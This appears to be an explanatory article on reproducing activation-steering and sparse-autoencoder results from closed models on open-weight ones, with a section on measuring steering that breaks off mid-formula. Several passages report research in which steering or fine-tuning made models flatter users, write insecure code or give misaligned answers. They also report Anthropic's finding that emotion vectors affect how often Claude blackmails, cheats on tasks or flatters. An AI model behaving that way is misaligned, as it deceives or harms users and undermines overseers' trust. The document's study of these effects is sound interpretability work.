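# Reproducing activation steering and feature-editing results in open-weight language models

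## Steering a language model by editing its activations

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing the prompt or the model's learned weights. Some researchers use steering to control a model's style or behaviour, while others use it to test what an internal pattern represents. For example, if a pattern represents a bridge, strengthening it should make the model mention bridges more often.

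Companies ran the best-known demonstrations on their own closed models. Outsiders cannot rerun them because only the developer can access a closed model's weights and activations. They instead try the same interventions on open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Many of these attempts are based on a paper and a public demo that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in May 2024.

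### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts compute a change and add it to the vector, so the vector is a running sum of the layers' contributions. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes it as the "main thoroughfare for information flow" in the model. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token, chooses one, appends it to the text and repeats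 the process.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, so unlike the weights, they change with the input. Anyone who has the weights can stop the computation after, say, layer 18, read the 4,096 numbers for a token, change them, and let the remaining layers continue from the changed values. Mechanically, steering involves little more than this, but it is hard to know which direction to move the activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

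The usual approach relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space. Moving the activations along that direction should strengthen the concept, and moving them the opposite way should weaken it. Under a related hypothesis, superposition, a model with 4,096 numbers per token could represent many more than 4,096 concepts, because a high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. If so, researchers can't identify the concepts by reading the numbers one at a time and need another way to find the directions.

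### Where a steering vector comes from

The simplest way to compute a steering vector uses two sets of prompts, one that shows the concept and one that does not. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts the second set's average from the first's. This removes what the two sets have in common but keeps any unintended differences, so if the angry prompts are also shorter than the others, the "anger" vector will partly represent shortness. The method also requires the researcher to choose the concept beforehand.

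A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, produces directions without anyone naming concepts first. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on a large sample of the first model's activations. Its job is to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. The encoder decides how active every feature is. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the activation of feature $i$ on a token with activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is

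$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right),$$

where $\mathbf{W}^{enc}_i$ is the pattern that the encoder looks for, $b^{enc}_i$ is an offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the $F$ features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}.$$

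Here $\mathbf{c}$ is another offset, the same for every token. The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and this is the part that people use as a steering vector. Training adjusts all of these quantities to minimise the average of

$$\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert\, f_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises all feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features on every token, and no single feature would have to correspond to anything recognisable. The penalty also pushes the activations of the features that do fire below their proper values. Many newer SAEs achieve sparsity in other ways. The SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team released in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) keep only the 50 or 100 most active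 features on each token and set the rest to zero. Google DeepMind's recent SAEs, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), give each feature its own threshold and set any activation below it to zero.

This training rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. Templeton and colleagues concede that these are a proxy for interpretability, and that the field has no ground truth to optimise instead. The training produces a numbered list of directions, and somebody has to work out what each one represents.

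When there are thousands or millions of features, another language model usually labels them. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (September 2024), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a typical procedure. For each feature, Goodfire collected passages that activate it weakly as well as strongly, asked Claude what they had in common, and used the answer as the label. To score a label, Goodfire gave a language model the label, one passage that activates the feature and one that does not, and counted how often the model picked the right passage. A harder version mixed one passage that activates the feature with three taken from features with similar labels. Both the labels and the scores are based on the text that activates a feature, so they may not describe what happens when someone amplifies it.

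Lin and Chanin (2026) describe a cheaper way to label SAE directions in *Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fed the directions to a model that Anthropic had trained to translate activations into English, and got passable descriptions for some of them. They do not know why this works, and they tell readers to take the result with a "massive block of salt".

### The founding demonstration: Claude 3 Sonnet

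By early 2024, researchers had shown that SAEs could find recognisable features in small models. Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would also work on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, in the same version that customers were using. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose the middle because they expected abstract concepts there, and the residual stream because it is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with.

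On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionary missed a good part of what the model computes. About 65% of the 34 million features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million live ones. These did not cover everything Sonnet could talk about, since it could list all the London boroughs but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

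To find a feature, they mostly ran a prompt on the subject and checked which features were most active. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature was one for the Golden Gate Bridge itself, ahead of one for the word "bridge" in several languages. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand passages that activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Almost all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, in languages from Greek to Japanese. The feature also responded strongly to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Weaker activations were on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks.

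That is evidence about what the feature responds to. To test how it affects the model, the researchers clamped it, holding its activation at a fixed value whatever the input. At every token, they split the activation vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed only that feature in the reconstruction, added the unchanged error back, and let the later layers run. They expressed the clamped value as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data.

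For the Golden Gate feature the multiple was 10. Asked about its physical form, Sonnet would normally give an answer like "I have no physical form, I am an AI model". According to Anthropic's announcement of the paper, the clamped model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and that "my physical form is the iconic bridge itself". Other features took other values:

- At 5 times its maximum, a feature for sycophantic praise led Sonnet to flatter a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". The normal answer corrected the user.
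- At 5 times its maximum, a feature for insecure code led the model to write a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security hole.
- At only twice its maximum, a feature for inner conflict changed the answer to a user who had asked the model to forget a word. Unsteered, Sonnet claimed to have forgotten it; steered, it repeated the word and explained that it cannot forget things.

The researchers typically tried values between −10 and 10, and the output degenerated into repetition at around 100 times the maximum. Interesting effects usually required values higher than any the feature reached on ordinary text. The researchers guessed that this is because related features normally activate together, so a single feature has to be unnaturally strong to make up for the missing ones.

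Later the same week, Anthropic let visitors to its website talk to a Claude with the bridge feature turned up, for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model, when asked how to spend $10, recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll, and that its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate" because of the bird's "striking orange color" (Willison, *Golden Gate Claude*).

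The demo made steering famous, but it gave outsiders few details to work from. Anthropic did not disclose Sonnet's size, left the units off some of the plots, and displayed its examples with a simplified tokenizer. It described the layer's location only as "halfway through" the model. Its page about the demo does not state a steering strength, so outsiders can't tell whether the public version used the paper's factor of 10. The paper shows the effects of clamping in individual transcripts but does not report how often a clamped feature changed the answer across a fixed set of prompts, so a reproduction has no success rate to match.

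Templeton and colleagues compared feature steering with the subtraction method in seven cases where steering with a feature had worked. For each case, they built a difference vector from the handful of example texts that had led them to the feature. In two cases, gender bias and agreement, the difference vector steered about as well as the feature. In the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the feature gave useful results. Because the comparison included only cases where the feature was known to work, the difference vectors could at best match it. Each vector was also averaged from only one or two positive and negative examples, and the researchers tuned its strength by hand. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the older method might do as well or better with more examples. They valued SAEs for the chance to find concepts that nobody had thought to look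 for.

### Open models, public dictionaries and tools

To try any of this elsewhere, an outsider needs a model with public weights, an SAE trained on one of its layers, and software that can edit the model's activations as it runs. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so most people use a published one.

The first large public sets of SAEs date from 2024. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* announced the original Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 models, with demos that people could use without writing code. That October, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) published 256 SAEs in *Llama Scope*, covering every layer and sublayer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,000 or 128,000 features each. In January 2025, Goodfire released an SAE for a single layer of each of two models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The 70B model brought outsiders nearer to commercial scale.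 By February 2026, Goodfire had retired both the demo and the programming access for its own steering interface, but the downloadable SAEs do not depend on either.

Among the newer sets, Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 at five sizes, and *Qwen-Scope* covers seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters. Individual researchers have added more. By autumn 2026, the open-source platform Neuronpedia also listed SAEs for Gemma 4, both sizes of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The table lists the sets whose layers are documented.

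| SAEs | Open-weight models | Layers | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | all | He and colleagues |
| Goodfire (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B; Llama 3.3 70B | 19; 50 | Goodfire |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | all | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B | all | *Qwen-Scope* |
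| Adam Karvonen's Qwen3 SAEs | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 14B and 32B | 14, 18, 20 and 32 | Lin and Chanin |
| Bartosz Cywiński's Olmo SAE | Olmo 3 32B | 32 | Lin and Chanin |

Neuronpedia is also where many people first steer a model. Each feature's page shows its label, the passages that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes, and visitors can turn the feature up or down in a chat window. Gemma Scope 2 alone accounts for more than 64 million entries. Researchers who need control over the details write code instead. The open-source library NNsight lets them read and change activations during a run. The same script can run on their own machine or on a shared service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which according to *NNsight and NDIF* hosts models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. Model size is no longer much of an obstacle to steering itself. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports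 that Goodfire steered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, in the middle of its reasoning.

The public SAEs differ from Anthropic's in ways that matter for a reproduction, including the text they were trained on. Sonnet's SAEs were trained without chat-formatted conversations and still worked on a chat model. Goodfire, working with Llama 3 8B, found that SAEs trained on web text transferred less well to chat, and it settled on a collection of real user conversations. McDougall and colleagues offer both kinds, one set for the base models and another that they trained further on Gemma's own replies to users. However, six of the seven Qwen models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models, which have had no chat training, so anyone who steers the chat version of one of these is using directions learned from the base model.

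The other difference is size. The largest SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have about a million features, and most public ones have far fewer, while the one that contained the Golden Gate feature had 34 million. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE became more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training text reached roughly one over the number of live features. If that rule carries over to other models, an SAE with 64,000 features would probably have features only for concepts that occur at least about once in 64,000 tokens. Someone looking for a particular landmark may still find it, or may have to use a broader feature, such as the one for monuments and tourist attractions in Anthropic's 1-million-feature SAE.

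## What counts as reproducing a result from a closed model

A direct reproduction repeats the same procedure on the same system, while a conceptual reproduction tests the same claim on a different system. For a closed model such as Claude, outsiders can only attempt a conceptual reproduction. They rebuild the procedure on an open-weight model from the published description and see whether the same kind of effect appears. One attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude used a different model, SAE and landmark, and aimed to make Llama 3.1 8B talk about the Eiffel Tower.

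Other people can directly reproduce a published result on an open model. For example, researchers disagree about whether Llama 3.1 405B can notice an injected concept, but anyone with enough computing power can run the same weights and look for the reason they disagree. Outsiders can't do this when a result on Llama conflicts with one on Claude, because they don't have Claude's weights.

### From an open model back to a closed one

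The argument that connects the two models runs as follows:

1. A developer reports that some procedure produced an effect in its closed model.
2. The procedure on the open-weight model matches the developer's in the respects that matter.
3. The effect appears in the open model, or it does not.
4. So the developer's claim gains or loses support.

Most disputes are about whether the replication matches the original experiment closely enough. Nobody knows beforehand which differences matter, and outsiders often don't know what the developer did. Claude's size is secret, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how much smaller an 8-billion-parameter Llama is, or whether the effect needs a larger model. Post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) also differs between companies, and a base model has not had any. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o has 2.1 million features, while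 a typical public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has 131,000, so a feature missing from the public SAE may still exist in the Llama model.

Researchers reproducing a result from a closed model often have to guess which layer to use. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions, mostly at a layer "about two-thirds of the way through the model". Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, took this to mean layer 21 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, took it to mean layer 31 of 46 in Gemma 2 27B. Both choices are reasonable, but layers at the same relative depth may not have the same function in different models.

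The code can also differ. Sofroniew and colleagues steered "the same middle layers" without listing them, and Hong steered only one layer. Small bugs can matter as much as these differences. Hong counted how many of 171 emotion vectors promote the emotion's own name as an output token, and set 20 as the pass mark. The first version of the code found 9 because it searched for words like "excited" without the space that usually precedes them in Llama's vocabulary. After Hong corrected this, the count was 57.

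Numerical precision can stop an experiment. When Hollowell ran Gemma 2 27B in float16, a 16-bit number format, the activations at layer 31 included invalid values. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, worked. Hollowell compared its emotion vectors with 32-bit versions on a subset of the data and found cosine similarities of at least 0.9998, where 1 means the same direction, so precision made almost no difference once the model ran properly. Hollowell cites Jeong (2026), which extracted emotion vectors from twelve small models, as evidence that other implementation choices can reduce the correlation between studies to 0.02 or 0.03, which is practically no agreement.

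Differences between the two procedures matter less when the effect appears. If it still appears with a different model, SAE and code, it probably did not depend on a quirk of the original set-up, although the open model might produce the same behaviour for another reason. When the effect doesn't appear, any of those differences could explain the failure.

### Universality and null results

The weight of a null result also depends on how similar language models are. Universality is the assumption that separately trained models learn similar features. Under the strong form, models trained on similar text learn the same features and use them in the same way, so any capable model should have a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it should have much the same effect. Under the weak form, models share general principles but differ in the details. One model might have a single bridge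 feature, while another represents the bridge with several features or in different layers.

Bayes' rule shows what this does to the evidence. Let $R$ mean that the closed-model effect is real, and $N$ that a reproduction on an open model finds nothing. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid N)}{P(\text{not } R \mid N)} = \frac{P(N \mid R)}{P(N \mid \text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)}.$$

Suppose the original effect is equally likely to be real or spurious, and that if it was spurious, the reproduction would still have a 20% chance of finding it through some error of its own. Under strong universality, a real effect might have a 90% chance of appearing in the open model. A null result would then lower the probability that the original effect was real from 50% to 11%, and a positive result would raise it to 82%. Under weak universality, a real effect might have only a 50% chance of appearing,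 so a null result would lower the probability to 38% and a positive result would raise it to 71%. These inputs are invented, but in general, the less alike the models are, the less either result should change our confidence in the original effect.

A poor match between procedures also lowers the chance that a real effect will show up. If that chance falls to 20%, the same as for a spurious effect, the experiment provides no evidence about the original result.

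A null result can still be strong evidence against a broader claim. A well-run replication that fails on Llama is a counterexample to "language models have emotion vectors that change their preferences", if that claim is meant to cover every model, but not to "Claude Sonnet 4.5 has emotion vectors that change its preferences". The three cases below test broad and narrow claims to different degrees.

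### "Misaligned persona" features in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for its cause inside GPT-4o, which the company had developed.

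They trained an SAE on the middle layer of the base model, then applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or code. On 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, they ranked features by how much their average activation had risen. They kept the top 1,000 and steered the original model with each, at 0.4 times the typical size of the activations. For the 40 most effective, they tried a range of strengths and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten features.

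The most powerful of the ten features was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a persona without rules. The researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o had learned these personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad examples amplified them.

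Two other researchers reproduced part of this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in 2025, using SAEs they trained and released. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reused those SAEs and added two Gemma models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice in the same field, so that comparing the two would cancel out changes due to the subject alone. From the features that differed most between the copies, they picked about 30 per model whose labels suggested a link to misalignment, and steered with each.

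To measure misalignment, they sampled 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, and an LLM judge scored every answer for alignment and coherence. The table gives the share of misaligned answers after fine-tuning, across the three subjects, and after steering an aligned copy with the model's best feature. They used OpenAI's 10% limit on incoherence for steering.

| Model | SAE features | Misaligned after fine-tuning | Misaligned after steering |
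|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 23–27% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 131,000 | 21–27% | 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 17–28% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 25–35% | 62% |

The best feature in Gemma 3 is active on attempts to jailbreak the assistant into an "evil" mode, much like OpenAI's toxic persona feature. The steering figures are for the best of 25 to 39 candidate features per model, and only 25 of the 126 candidates caused any coherent misalignment. Still, randomly chosen features caused far less misalignment. In the three smaller models, the average random feature produced at most 0.2% misaligned answers at its most effective strength, compared with 2% to 5% for the hand-picked ones. Strengthening one assistant-related feature in a misaligned Llama model also cut its rate of misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%.

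The agreement between the two open-weight reproductions is also encouraging. The 2025 work compared activations at the last token before the model's reply, while Vetter and colleagues averaged them over the whole prompt except the system message. Even so, the 2025 work had already reported three of the four Llama features that Vetter and colleagues found to induce misalignment.

A negative finding also held in Vetter and colleagues' models. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written data caused almost no misalignment unless the model also became incoherent. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned three of their models on human-written web documents that strongly activate the persona features, after a language model had cleaned them up into question-and-answer form. The highest misalignment rate was under 5%, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent. When a language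 model instead wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents, the misalignment rate reached 10%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent.

The open-weight work tested the general claim that models have persona features before the harmful fine-tuning and that these features can push behaviour in either direction. The claim held in three model families. The work did not test some of OpenAI's more specific findings. In the GPT-4o models OpenAI examined, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers. Vetter and colleagues did not try to use a feature as an early warning. They also cannot say why the effect was largest in Gemma 3, which was both their largest model and the one with the largest SAE.

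### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic built their emotion vectors without an SAE. Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, or 205,200 in all. The researchers averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards. They then averaged the results over all the stories for an emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. They also removed directions along which activations vary a lot in emotionally neutral text.

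To test whether the emotion vectors affect Claude's preferences, the researchers had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to defrauding the elderly. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to score players from head-to-head results. Activities tended to have higher ratings if they activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower ratings if they activated "hostile" (−0.74). The researchers then steered on the words describing half of the activities, at 0.5 times the average size of the activations. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's correlation with the ratings and its steering effect was 0.85.

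Hong repeated this part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the same number of stories and the same activities. The vectors reproduced well. The intended emotion's vector was the closest match in nine of twelve short scenarios that imply an emotion without naming it. The correlations with preference were close to Claude's, at −0.71 for "hostile" and 0.70 for "content", which Hong used in place of "blissful".

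The steering result did not reproduce. Steering with "content" lowered the ratings by 4.6 points, and steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Only 3 of the 35 emotions moved the ratings in the expected direction, and the correlation that had been 0.85 in Claude was −0.962. Hong counts this correlation as a pass because the criterion is based only on its size, not its sign. The strong correlation suggests that the vectors affect Llama's choices in some orderly way. But the original claim was that positive emotions make an activity more attractive, and in Llama they made the steered activities slightly less attractive on average.

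Hong's explanation is that Llama's safety training makes it respond to positive emotions by rejecting unsafe activities much more strongly, which lowers the average. This is probably not the full explanation, because an earlier run on the same Llama model, with the same safety training, gave the expected sign for all ten emotions in the sign check. That run, described in Hong's blog post on the same project, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (2026), was smaller, with 30 emotions and 1,500 stories.

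Hong also attributes the tiny shifts to Llama's narrower range of ratings, about 690 points compared with 2,500 for Claude. But that range is only 3.6 times narrower, and the shift for the positive emotion was 46 times smaller. Hong acknowledges that steering one layer, where Anthropic steered several, could affect the size of the shifts. This might explain some of the remaining difference, but nobody can check without knowing which layers Anthropic used.

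Hollowell tested a different part of the claim, about how the emotion vectors are arranged. In Claude, the vectors vary most along a direction that corresponds to valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and second most along one that corresponds to arousal (how intense it is). Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of 205,200 stories and ran them through the base version of Gemma 2 27B. In Gemma, the leading direction accounted for 26.7% of the variation, against about 27% in Claude, and its correlation with human ratings of valence was 0.72, against 0.81 in Claude. The correlation for arousal was 0.67, against 0.66 in Claude, but it appeared only with all 171 emotions and only in late layers, so Hollowell does not count the arousal result as replicated.

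The match on valence is less impressive than it looks because some of it comes from the meanings of words. Gemma's token embeddings already correlate with human valence ratings at 0.48 before the first layer processes them. One would therefore expect some match in almost any language model, whether or not emotions play a role in the model's behaviour.

Other models also have a valence direction, but it develops differently across their layers. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. In the Gemma model the structure is clearest at layer 16 and then fades, while in Apertus it builds gradually and settles around layer 20. Weak universality predicts this pattern, which is a reason to distrust any rule that carries a layer over from one model to another. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language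 Models* (2026) found that steering with emotion vectors changed behaviour in models of 124 million to 3 billion parameters, although the structure of the emotions differed from that in frontier models.

Together, these studies support the claim that language models represent emotions as directions, with pleasantness as a major axis. In the full-scale test on Llama, the directions did not shift the model's preferences in the expected way. Anthropic also reported that emotion vectors affect how often Claude resorts to blackmail, cheats on tasks or flatters users. Hong reproduced only the first part of the paper and Hollowell left out steering, so neither tested these effects.

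### The Jacobian lens and the "workspace"

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. The researchers argue that language models have something that works similarly: a small set of representations that a model can report, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

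To find these representations they developed the Jacobian lens, which gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at every layer. If someone nudges the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, the final layer changes at every position $s$ from $t$ onwards. For a very small nudge, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes the change. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

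$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\; s \geq t}\; \frac{\partial\, h_{\text{final},s}}{\partial\, h_{\ell,t}}.$$

They then multiplied $J_\ell$ on the left by $W_U$, the matrix that converts the model's last-layer output into a score for each token. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction at layer $\ell$ that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce a particular token, immediately or later. These directions can be used as steering vectors, or to list the words that a given activation makes the model more likely to say.

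In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If Claude was about to say "soccer", they replaced its soccer direction with the rugby one, and Claude said "rugby". Over many swaps, the new item was among Claude's five most likely answers 88% of the time. They also split each ordinary concept vector, made by subtraction, into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, yet swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. This is the main evidence that the lens directions have a special role in what Claude can report.

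Anthropic repeated key results on two more of its own models, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It also commissioned *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, whose author built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B with two junior researchers, using 25 prompts. They expected some results to differ in a weaker model and looked for "broadly similar phenomena", the standard that weak universality suggests. They met that standard, but one difference concerns how to interpret the original result.

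A model might complete the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" in two steps, arriving first at France and then at Paris. Or it might have only a general direction for Frenchness, which it combines with the request for a capital. In the second case, swapping out France and swapping out Paris should work about equally well in the middle layers. In Claude, swapping the country worked much better than swapping the capital, and the reviewer treats this as good evidence for two steps. On some of the Qwen prompts the reviewer examined, the two swaps were about equally effective, so the case for two-step reasoning is weaker in Qwen, even though the lens itself works there.

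*J-space, open models* reports a larger set of measurements on open models. Elie planned the six experiments with an AI agent, then let the agent run them almost autonomously and write most of the article. Elie acknowledges the risks, writing "i'm not an expert in this domain". The experiments mostly address questions Anthropic left open, such as how long a nudge keeps affecting the output and when the structure forms during training. They extend the original work more than they test it, and none repeats the comparison between the lens part of a concept vector and the remainder.

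One of these measurements provides direct evidence about universality. For each model, the agent computed lens directions for 4,096 common tokens and compared how the directions are arranged relative to one another. The similarity score is 1 for identical arrangements and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Two separate fits of the lens to the same model scored about 0.997, while two different models at the same relative depth scored between 0.5 and 0.7. The models share a good deal of structure, but far less than strong universality would predict.

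Another result changed when the agent checked it. If the middle layers retain information, a nudge there should have a lasting effect on the output. It seemed to in text samples of 128 tokens, where a nudge in the middle layers of a Qwen model had 56% as much effect after 96 tokens as after 12. In samples of 4,096 tokens, the figure was 26%, and the effect kept declining. Much of the apparent persistence came from using short samples. The agent caught this problem, but the reviewer's advice to check any lens built by "a fairly autonomous coding agent" applies to all six experiments.

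*J-Lens* describes an unsuccessful replication on GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. The reviewer warns that tests of the lens must suit the model's ability, because a lens can't reveal the intermediate steps of a problem that the model can't solve. The failure on GPT-2 may show the limits of the claim, but it is little evidence against the result in Claude.

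## How a steering effect is measured

Vetter and colleagues measured steering by the share of misaligned answers, Hong by shifts in Elo ratings, and Templeton and colleagues mostly showed what the steered model wrote. These measures can give different results for the same vector. A vector that makes a model more likely to pick "Yes" may not visibly change its essays, and one that makes it mention a bridge in every essay may also make the essays unreadable.

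Even a single project may need several measures. In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) scored harmful answers with a safety classifier, answers about stereotypes with a string search, exam questions by exact match, and sycophancy with an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output). They complain that steering studies also differ in their datasets and in how they define the target behaviour, which makes their results hard to compare.

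### Transcripts, answer probabilities and keyword counts

A transcript shows that an effect is possible but not how often it happens. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often steering works in three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They steered each model towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts at up to 45 strengths, and had GPT-5-nano sort the 1.4 million answers into three groups. Answers were under-steered if they lacked the concept, over-steered if they didn't address the prompt coherently, and successful if they did address it coherently and included the concept.

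Between 11% and 23% of the answers were successful, depending on the model and how the vector was computed. These figures seem to pool all the steering strengths, including ones too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength should do better. But even if only one answer in five succeeds, someone who tries ten prompts has about an 89% chance of getting at least one successful transcript to publish. Some prompts bring up the concept without steering, so Fan and colleagues dropped every prompt-concept pair whose unsteered answer already counted as a success.

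Many researchers avoid judging free text by giving the model a question with two possible answers and comparing the scores, or logits, that the model converts into probabilities. If $y_+$ is the answer that shows the target behaviour and $y_-$ is the other one, the model's propensity for the behaviour is

$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-).$$

This measure takes little compute, needs no judge, and detects effects too small to change the answer. That sensitivity is also a weakness, because a large rise in $m$ may barely change the model's answers. With only two possible answers, the probability of $y_+$ is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so raising $m$ from −6 to −3 raises the probability from 0.2% to 4.7%, and the model still nearly always gives the other answer. Multiple choice also can't show whether steering has damaged the model's prose. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation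 and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, acknowledge that free text is what ultimately matters. They used multiple choice because free text is hard to score objectively and because earlier work had found that results from the two generally agree.

A researcher can measure steering in free text by counting the answers that contain a keyword, such as "Golden Gate", with and without steering. The count would miss an answer that describes the bridge without naming it, and it would include one that repeats "Golden Gate" until it runs out of tokens. Such repetition is common. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, steered base and chat versions of four open models towards 60 concepts. When steering added the concept, the text became much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt, partly because it repeated itself.

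Perplexity, a common check on fluency, does not reliably catch endless repetition. It measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and repetitive text is highly probable. Macocco and colleagues found that a simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, agreed better with a judge's fluency scores.

### The three-score rubric

Many steering researchers now use some version of the rubric from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing ways to control a language model. An LLM judge gives each steered answer three scores, each of which is 0, 1 or 2:

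- The concept score, $c$, is for how well the answer incorporates the concept.
- The instruction score, $i$, is for how well the answer relates to the user's request.
- The fluency score, $f$, is for how fluent the answer is.

The overall score is their harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c} + \dfrac{1}{i} + \dfrac{1}{f}},$$

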